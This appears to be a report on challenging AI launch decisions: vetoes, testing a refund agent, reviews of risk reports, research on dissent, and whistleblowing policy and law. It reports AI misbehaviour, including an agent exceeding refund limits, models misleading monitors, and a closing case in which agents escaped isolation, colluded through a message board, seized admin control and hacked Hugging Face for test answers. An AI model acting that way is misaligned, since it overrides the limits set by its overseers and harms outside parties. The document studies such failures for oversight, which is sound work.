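Many product managers would object that waiting for a challenger's approval slows everyone down. If a challenger takes three days to review each of 40 updates a year, the updates wait 120 days in total, even if 39 of them are harmless. The appliance chain could set a deadline, so that an update launches after two days unless the challenger objects. This turns a required approval into a veto. The change seems fine for a new greeting message but unwise for a model that can send refunds on its own, because a dangerous update could launch without review while the challenger is ill.

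A more serious objection is that a veto gives people a reason to hide problems. An engineer may mention an odd test result to a colleague who can only give advice, but keep quiet if that colleague could cancel the launch. Suppose an adviser hears about 90% of real problems and gets 40% of those fixed, so the company corrects 36%. After she receives a veto, she hears about only 50% but gets 90% of those fixed, so the company corrects 45%. If she heard about fewer than 40%, the company would correct fewer problems than it did before she had the veto.

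These figures are invented, but they illustrate what a company should watch after it gives someone a veto. If teams report fewer problems, the models could have improved or the teams could have stopped reporting what they find, and independent tests can help distinguish the two. It is also harder to withhold information from challengers who can see test results and logs without asking for them. OpenAI's monitors have this advantage because they examine a model's activity directly. Researchers could still try to run a model outside the system, and The Insider reports that OpenAI continuously checks for this.

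A challenger may also be afraid to use a veto, because people can see the delay but not any harm it prevented. If she follows the stopping rule properly, most of her pauses may turn out to have been unnecessary, and after several of these she may start approving things she doubts. Her manager should therefore judge each pause by what she knew at the time, not by whether the danger proved real.

A limited power to pause could reduce all of these problems. The appliance chain could let its challenger hold any update for two days without approval, and require a senior executive's agreement for a longer hold. This fits the stopping rule, because a short pause does so little harm that weak evidence can justify it, unlike a long one. An engineer would also have less reason to hide an odd result if mentioning it risked a two-day delay rather than the whole launch. An executive who refuses to extend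 the hold should have to give signed, written reasons.

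## The evidence a challenger needs and how a challenge is carried out

A two-day hold gives the appliance chain's challenger time to check whether his worry is justified, but he still needs evidence. Suppose the chain turns its AI model into an agent that can pay refunds. The agent may refund up to $50 on an order by itself, and staff must approve anything larger. The product team reports that "the agent stays within its permissions", because it broke no rule in 300 tests.

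### One challenge from start to finish

The challenger first makes the claim precise enough to test. Two refunds of $40 on the same order are each under the $50 limit but add up to $80, so he asks the product team whether that would break the rule. The team agrees that it would, and the claim becomes "the agent never refunds more than $50 on one order without staff approval". He also notes the model's version and the tools it can use, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.

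He then asks what enforces the limit. If the payment software rejected every refund that took an order's total refunds above $50, the agent couldn't break the rule, so he would test the software. The chain's software rejects single payments above $50 but doesn't add up payments on the same order. Only a written instruction to the model forbids split refunds, so he has to test the model's behaviour.

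Next he gets the evidence behind the claim, including the test conversations, the payment records, the scoring rules and any tests the team ran but didn't report. He finds that only 60 of the 300 tests involved a customer who wanted more than $50. The other 240 gave the agent no reason to break the rule, so they provide almost no evidence about whether it would.

If the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each independent test, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

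p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This upper limit is about 4.9% with 60 relevant tests and would be about 1% with 300. If 2,000 customers a month want more than $50, the clean result is compatible with as many as 97 violations a month. The true number could also be zero, so he needs a test of his own.

The challenger writes 200 new conversations and runs them in a copy of the system that pays no real money. He decides beforehand what will count as a violation, so that he can't adjust the standard after seeing the results. He counts refunds from the payment records, because the agent's account of what it did could be wrong. In 40 of the conversations, the customer asks for a large refund in several small payments. The agent exceeds the refund limit in six of these 40 and in none of the other 160.

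Six out of 40 is 15%, but it would be unfair to tell the chain's managers that the agent breaks the rule 15% of the time, because he chose requests likely to cause trouble. If 2% of the 2,000 customers ask for split payments, the chain should expect about six violations a month (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.15). He gives the team all 200 conversations so it can repeat the test.

He wrote in his objection that the agent exceeded the limit in six of 40 conversations about split payments. He recommended that the payment software add up the refunds on each order and reject any that take the total above $50, and that staff approve every second refund on an order until it does. The team can check these facts and knows what would resolve the objection. If he had written only "I'm not comfortable with this agent", he might have been sincere and even correct, but the team wouldn't have known what to change. Some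 real faults, such as a flattering tone, are hard to describe more precisely than that, so objections to them are easier to overrule.

The team has to answer in writing whether it accepts the facts, whether it accepts the change, and why. Suppose it accepts the facts but rejects the change, arguing that six violations a month, at an average of $70 over the limit, would cost $420, while the extra approvals would take $1,500 of staff time. This is a good argument, and the challenger could lose to it without having been ignored. He replies that customers may share the trick online, and that if 20% of them asked for split payments, the cost would rise to $4,200. The two sides now agree about the agent but still disagree about how fast the trick would spread.

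A senior manager decides to launch on Monday without the extra approvals and to change the payment software within a month. The record should include her name, her reasons, the deadline and the challenger's remaining objection that split refunds will multiply before the software is ready. It should also include what would reopen the decision, such as ten violations in a week. A written record is needed because people might later misremember having held the view that turned out to be right. After a month, the payment records will show whose forecast was better.

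### How access limits what a challenger can find

The challenger found the split refunds because he could read the payment records and run a copy of the system. With less access, he might have found only part of the problem, or none of it.

| Access to | What he could learn about the agent | What he could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, by chatting with it | It promises split refunds | Whether it pays them |
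| Payment and tool records | What it actually paid | Faults that his conversations don't trigger |
| The team's tests and scoring rules | Only 60 of the 300 tests were relevant | Faults that neither he nor the team thought of |
| Training data and the model's internal workings | A pattern that could have taught it a fault | How often the fault appears in live use |
| The staff who built it | Problems that nobody wrote down | Whatever they don't know or won't mention |

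Suppose the vendor trained the model on old messages in which a supervisor approved large refunds by writing "fine by me", and the model learned to treat that phrase as approval, whoever writes it. A challenger who can only chat with the agent could hold 1,000 conversations without using those words. If he can search the training data for phrases that came just before large refunds, he might find the phrase in an afternoon. He would still have to try it on the agent, because a pattern in the data doesn't prove that the model learned it.

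The challenger should have the whole conversation log, or at least draw the sample himself. Suppose ten of last month's 1,000 conversations went badly. If he draws 100 at random, he has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the product team picks the 100, his chance depends on the team, and even an honest team may pick conversations it finds easy to explain.

### Contesting a risk report

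AI developers make much broader claims than the appliance chain's, and support them with long arguments. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which it would have relied on such a report under its policy, so the pilot was partly practice. In the summary by METR (2025), the independent evaluator, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope.

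A critic can contest an argument like this without testing the model. She can dispute a fact, or accept the fact and deny that it supports the conclusion. For example, if a company says its monitoring catches 99% of harmful actions, she could ask whether the model was trying to hide those actions in the tests. She can also look for a danger the argument leaves out, or dispute whether a new model is similar enough to the previous one for the old assessment to apply.

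A challenger can accept each risk estimate in a report and still dispute the total. Anthropic's pilot report covered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside reader's account. If each of nine independent routes carried a 0.5% risk (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe would be about 4.4% (1 − 0.995⁹). A reviewer who checks only one route at a time could miss the combined risk.

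METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team both reviewed the pilot report. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see, so readers can tell which conclusions rest on METR's word.

Anthropic published both reviews alongside its report. The report's core team largely agreed with them and listed possible improvements in an appendix. It thought that more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but decided to publish without waiting for a consensus. This resembles the last step of the refund challenge, in which the dissent stays on the record after the decision. Waiting for everyone to agree could have delayed the report for months or encouraged the reviewers to soften their criticism.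 But by the banks' test of influence, changes that Anthropic had already made would count for more than a list of possible improvements.

In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the report and then a revised version dated 3 March, which it expected the public version to resemble. It published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed, and promised another if later changes materially affected its opinions. Tying each review to a dated version is a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise revise a report after a reviewer had endorsed it.

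This time METR saw a draft of the internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used its own measurements of the length of tasks the model can complete and early results from several unreleased evaluations. A reviewer with its own evidence depends less on what the company chooses to share. Even so, METR was mainly judging Anthropic's argument, which is a narrower job than making its own case for how dangerous the model is.

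METR's criticisms of another Anthropic document were more specific. Anthropic now publishes broader Risk Reports every three to six months, and the February 2026 report discussed whether its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about how they use its models, reframe the questions, and offer more finely graded answers. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, which could add to the danger.

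The number of people surveyed matters for the same reason as the number of refund tests. If a company asks 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace them and all say no, up to about 17% of all staff could still say yes. With 160 employees, that upper limit falls to about 2%. These sample sizes are invented. A larger survey also wouldn't help much if everyone misread the question.

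METR wrote two reviews of that report, one of the text as it stood on 27 April and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was therefore revising the text around the time of the review. The dates don't show which changes Anthropic made because of METR. Only a record that matched each objection with its answer could show that.

Readers' objections changed one of Anthropic's definitions. Its policy treated a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a sign that a model had crossed an important threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's current example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean two years of such progress in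 one, or 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily produce that much progress. The readers were challenging the criterion itself, which testing against the old wording could not have corrected.

### Anthropic's rules on reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out how staff and outsiders can criticise a Risk Report. Anthropic's experts draft the report and then ask colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. As in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The two receive the internal feedback with the report and must send both to the board and the Trust with their decision.

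Sending the feedback to the board prevents the executives from presenting only their own conclusion. At least 200 employees also get the unredacted report, and they can object if the public version leaves out something important. But the policy doesn't require anyone to answer each internal objection in writing, so the board may learn that a colleague objected without learning why the executives disagreed. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers pose similar or greater risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

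An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Otherwise, a review happens only if Anthropic or the trust asks for one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), says that the trust hadn't asked for one for the August 2026 report and that it should at least do so for the next one.

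Reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and an understanding of how tests can mislead. Neither their organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial stake in Anthropic, and those people can't have a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. It must consult the board about its choice and get the trust's approval. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

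The timing of outside reviews is a weakness, because a review could appear about five weeks after the trustees see the report, and the company may have acted on the report by then. The board and the trust get the report after the executives approve it, outside reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. It also usually asks trusted outsiders for comments before the executives decide, but those comments don't have to meet the same rules on independence or publication.

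### Whether assigned opposition works

Part of the job of Anthropic's internal reviewers is to find fault with their colleagues' arguments. People assigned to disagree may argue less well than people who actually disagree. The term "devil's advocate" for an assigned opponent comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had someone argue against each proposed saint.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan ran an influential experiment on assigned opposition in 1986. Groups worked on a business case in one of three ways. Some looked for a consensus. In others, one half proposed a plan and the other half attacked it as devil's advocates. The rest used dialectical inquiry, in which the two halves prepare opposing plans and debate the assumptions behind them. Judges rated the assumptions and plans of both kinds of opposition group above those of the consensus groups, but members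 of the opposition groups were less satisfied.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same among upwardly mobile middle managers. Groups with assigned conflict made better decisions and rethought their assumptions more, though they accepted the result less readily. With practice, they made better decisions in less time, so the first meeting is a poor test of the method. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that devil's advocacy groups made better recommendations than their best individual member, but consensus groups did not.

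A devil's advocate may help partly by getting people to share what only they know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which each team member had a clue that the others lacked, and the team needed all the clues to find the best answer. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that only talked, but had more personal friction. Knowledge can be split in the same way before an AI launch, when one engineer knows about an odd test result and another knows that customers will use the model in the way that produced it.

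Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, and describes her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much money to award an injury victim. All the participants began with a low figure, below $150,000. Some then read messages from a member who argued for a high figure. The researchers presented this member either as a sincere dissenter or as someone they had asked to play devil's advocate, and kept the arguments the same in both cases.

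Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, whereas those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly found more reasons for the view they already held. The method is meant to make people question that view.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The other group members didn't know what the first advocate believed, knew that the second disagreed with the position she argued, and knew that the third agreed with it. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the advocates, even the one known to believe what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone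 who is playing a role, since they can't hope to change her mind.

These findings are compatible with Schweiger's, because an assigned critic could be better than seeking consensus but worse than a sincere critic. The two groups also measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and a person can have many balanced thoughts about an injury and still award the wrong compensation.

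German researchers tested both kinds of dissent together. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then put them in groups of three, some of which agreed from the start and some of which didn't. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that could keep putting money into a losing choice. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to do so.

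This last result is more encouraging than Nemeth's for a company that wants a formal challenger, because it suggests that assigning the role needn't cancel the benefit of real disagreement. A company could copy the German design by asking everyone, privately and before the meeting, whether they would launch the model. If two of eight people say no, one of them should present the case against launching. If all eight say yes, appointing a devil's advocate is probably still better than having no challenger.

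Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies of assigned conflict and found that most of the experiments used students and left out leadership. None of the groups studied was deciding whether to release an AI model. A student who criticises a plan in an experiment doesn't risk her bonus, and nobody in the room can overrule her. At an AI company, an executive may have promised a launch date before the discussion begins, which could make a critic less effective than in the experiments.

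The results also vary with the task. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a business game instead of the written case, using 16 groups of students and eight groups of managers. Their participants were more satisfied with structured conflict than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. Dialectical inquiry also led groups to invest more in factories and research, which isn't necessarily a better decision. With only two groups of managers for each method, one unusual group could have changed the managers' results.

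In most of these experiments, people could only argue. The appliance chain's challenger could run a test, and six excess refunds in the payment records are the same evidence whether he doubted the agent himself or a manager told him to. His sincerity probably matters more earlier, when he decides what to test. Someone who really doubted the 300 clean results had a reason to read the conversations, while someone only assigned to object might have stopped at those results.

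## How staff without a formal role raise concerns

People who sincerely doubt a model often have no formal role in reviewing it. At the appliance chain, the first person to notice the split refunds might be a call-centre worker, because customers keep ringing her to ask about a second payment. She can't delay an update or demand the payment records, and she may not know the company has a challenger.

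An employee who is worried about certain payments would probably first ask her supervisor whether they are normal. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can make a formal report, which someone should investigate and, if it's serious, bring to the board. She could also tell a regulator or a journalist.

| Step | What should happen | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Informal question | A supervisor answers it or passes it on | The supervisor reassures her, and no record remains |
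| Formal report | The company records the concern and assigns someone to it | She never files it, or it falls outside the policy |
| Investigation | Someone establishes the facts | The investigator finds that nobody broke a rule and closes the file |
| Notice to the board | Directors ask what managers will do | The news arrives after the launch, or as one line in a summary |
| Outside disclosure | A regulator or the public learns of the problem | She fears losing her job, or the outsider can't check her claim |

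A concern can go unreported even when many people share it. Suppose ten call-centre workers see the split refunds and each has a 20% chance of reporting them. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports them is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If each worker assumes that a colleague has already reported them, and the individual chance drops to 5%, the chance that nobody does rises to about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

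### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic has published a policy for staff who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI workers who raise concerns, describes the version from last December in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Under that version, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president.

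The current scaling policy gives staff more choice. They can report to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the concern is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. That director doesn't have to come from outside the company's management, so an employee might want to find out who it is before reporting.

An engineer might also struggle to decide whether her concern is about the officer. At Anthropic, the same person is responsible for approving releases, interpreting the policy and receiving reports that someone has broken it. If she thinks a release broke the rules, the officer probably approved it and could also rule on what an ambiguous passage in the policy means. She would be wise to report to the other executive, even if she has no complaint about the officer personally.

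Staff can also ask questions without making a formal report. Anthropic added a route for informal inquiries in a revision issued internally in February 2026 and posted in March. An informal conversation doesn't itself start an investigation, so someone who may have misread a rule can check without accusing a colleague. But she may also leave believing that she has reported a breach, and then wait weeks for the result of an investigation that nobody has opened. The person she talks to could prevent this by asking whether she wants to make a formal report.

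Once a staff member reports a concern, Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and correct any breach it confirms. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those investigators rejected. Otherwise, managers could keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. The board hears sooner if an investigation confirms a breach involving a material safety risk. But a report that investigators wrongly reject in the first week of a quarter might take almost three months to reach the board, and Anthropic could release a model in that time.

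The reporting policy's biggest limit is that it covers only breaches of the scaling policy. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic followed every rule has no breach to report. The February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy probably made such cases more common, because it separated what Anthropic commits to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, and it describes the items in its safety roadmaps as public goals rather than hard commitments. So an engineer could show that Anthropic's security falls short of its own advice to the industry without showing that it had broken the scaling policy.

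Staff without a formal role have other options, such as criticising a draft Risk Report. Anthropic also has a broader whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy, which it mentions in its *Voluntary Commitments*. AIWI noted in December that Anthropic handled other misconduct and breaches of the law under policies it hadn't published, so outsiders can't easily judge how well those policies would serve someone worried about a danger that breaks no rule.

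### OpenAI's broader policy

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, adopted on 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in testing and new risks from a model's capabilities. Employees and contractors can take these concerns to the compliance team or report them anonymously through the company's Integrity Line.

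How OpenAI handles a report depends on how it classifies it. If an employee credibly alleges misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, an investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI says this process isn't a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

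Suppose a researcher tells the compliance team that she thinks a model is too deceptive to launch. The team finds that the advisory group saw her test results and that leadership approved the launch anyway. The review could properly end there, even if leadership was wrong. This is partly reasonable, because compliance staff are poorly placed to settle a technical dispute. But it means the channel works best for problems that decision-makers don't know about, and helps much less when someone thinks decision-makers have misjudged a problem they already know about.

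The classification can also be hard to predict. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that her colleagues skipped a required test usually won't know whether they did it intentionally, and so which category applies.

In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of its kind from any frontier AI company and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and little detail about the compliance team's independence. Many rivals disclose less about their policies. In answers published in November 2025 in Future of Life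 Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that wasn't public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

### What the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that internal policies don't usually create legal rights, and that American employment contracts typically let employers dismiss staff at will. Legal protections can also have gaps. In a 2024 open letter quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, current and former AI company employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

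California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. Its protection has two tiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The table compares these tiers with the EU's whistleblower directive.

| Law | Whom it protects | For which concerns | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, general tier | All employees with contracts under California law | Breaches of SB 53 | Not retaliate |
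| SB 53, "covered employees" | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, and serious dangers from a catastrophic risk even if nobody broke the law | Not retaliate or forbid disclosure. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and send the reporter monthly updates |
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of the EU law it covers | Not retaliate. Employers with at least 50 workers must offer a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months |

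A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a safety tester and a saleswoman at the same developer both learn that a model helps people make a nerve agent, and the company has fully complied with SB 53. The law would probably protect the tester if she reported the danger. The saleswoman probably isn't a covered employee, so for protection she would have to find a breach of some law or rely on the company's own policy. The Institute for Law & AI says the definition of "covered employee" is ambiguous, and a researcher who occasionally helps with evaluations might not know whether she is covered.

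Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't list journalists.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the employer must also give quarterly summaries of disclosures and responses to its officers and directors, except those whom a disclosure implicates. AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's January policy didn't expressly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly summaries, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

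Lawyers and critics disagree about what an employee could win if her employer punished her. Greenberg Traurig says covered employees can seek damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts lawsuits over which remedies are available. An employee may therefore be unable to find out what she could win before deciding whether to risk her job.

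The EU directive protects more kinds of people but mainly covers breaches of law. Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of that Act. Someone worried about a lawful but dangerous model might therefore have less protection in Paris than a safety tester has in San Francisco. EU law sometimes protects people who go to the press. OpenAI's summary of the rules for its European staff lists three situations where it does: the person has already reported the problem and got no appropriate action in time, reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or reasonably fears that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

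Contracts can discourage even legally protected disclosures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* describes a July 2024 letter in which whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators. Under OpenAI's current policy, staff may always go to an outside authority without telling the company. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers won't prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

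### Why staff stay silent or fail to persuade

Staff who report concerns internally can face retaliation. AIWI cites figures showing that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If both figures applied to the same 1,000 whistleblowers, and 100 of them suffered retaliation, 95 of the 750 who reported internally would have suffered it (about 13%), compared with five of the other 250 (2%).

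The two percentages describe different groups, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Part of it may come from secrecy rather than special hostility to internal reports, because an employer can't easily punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. The figures also come from financial cases, and AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers. Even so, the figures are a good reason to get legal advice early, as AIWI recommends.

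Fear of formal punishment is only one reason staff keep concerns to themselves. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from their bosses. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. Anti-retaliation policies can do little about informal exclusion, such as a colleague no longer inviting someone to lunch.

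People who speak up may still lack the power to change anything. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees, mostly software engineers, across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the participants' industry should exist. Personal insecurity and employers' incentives limited what participants could do. An engineer whose visa depends on her job, for example, has more to lose from arguing with her manager than a colleague who can resign. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns.

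In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues reported on interviews with 25 technology workers whose jobs involved AI ethics. The workers struggled to get attention for ethical problems at companies that cared mostly about launching products, and to express those problems in the numbers that managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they needed to persuade people. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. These workers had an official reason to object, so a call-centre worker with the same worry but no such reason would probably find it even harder to persuade people.

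All three samples are small or self-selected, and none can show what share of AI workers stay silent today. But they suggest that a better hotline would fix only part of the problem. It could help an employee who doesn't know where to take a concern, but one who expects her manager to put the launch date ahead of her objection may see no point in calling. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies.

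### The staff concerns of November 2026

Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models their companies hadn't released. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

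The sources described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

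This is testimony, mostly from people the public can't identify, about models that outsiders can't test. Two dozen sources are more credible than one, but they are a small fraction of the people at the two companies. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The claims about hidden reasoning are easier to check than the fear about profits, because a developer could show an outside evaluator the test records.

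In their replies to Axios, neither company disputed that employees are worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

It's unclear how many of the sources had used their companies' reporting channels first. Some may have tried and failed, while others may have seen no point in reporting a danger their bosses already knew about. The concern predated November. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), published in August, quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the attack on Hugging Face.

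Staff may also have had more influence than the November report suggests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. If an employee's objection led to the delay, that would be good evidence that someone with power had listened, but executives may have decided to delay without any such objection.

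## Cases at AI developers where controls were not used

Outsiders can rarely follow a concern inside an AI developer from the person who first noticed a problem to the decision that followed. In four cases they nearly can, because the company published its own review or a former employee described what happened. A company's review is good evidence of the mistakes it admits, but the company chooses what to include, and none of these reviews names the people who made the decisions.

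### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack by giving them practice targets in a test environment without direct internet access. It turns off some of its usual safeguards during these tests, because a model that refuses to hack would look less capable than it is. That left isolation as the main protection for people outside the test. OpenAI also had a tool that monitored for suspicious network activity, and on-call staff investigated its alerts.

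Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and tests got onto the internet without permission, left messages for each other on an internal service, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives dates for what its staff learned and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
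| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service | They took the service offline and began fixing the flaw |
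| 7 July | OpenAI describes no new finding | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Staff didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised a new alert | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
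| 20 July | Responders found evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The May observation is the least documented part of the case. The team may have told the engineers who ran the environment, or may have treated what it saw as an oddity of one experiment. The delay may also have affected the model. While agents could use the message board, OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack, and it found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded the model for using tools in unintended ways.

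On 27 June the on-call staff had a plausible reason to let the test run. Models were asked to hack as part of it, so an alert about apparent hacking could have seemed normal. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasoning. But tracing the activity to a test showed only where it had started. Agents had taken control of the internal service on 26 June, and responders didn't discover this until 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had broken the service. It's also unclear how much authority the on-call staff had. OpenAI says they "advised" that stopping wasn't required, so somebody else may have made the decision.

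By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, and responders dealt with the flaw quickly. Eight days earlier, staff had traced the June alert to a message board. However, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who were best placed to delay a restart, didn't yet know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. The third of the four links in a successful challenge, the hearing, clearly failed here.

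The restart on 7 July was probably the best remaining chance to prevent the attack. The repairs addressed how the agents had taken over the service, but not why they had done it or whether they would try another way. The agents reached the internet through a different flaw within about a day. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart or what that person knew about the events of May and June.

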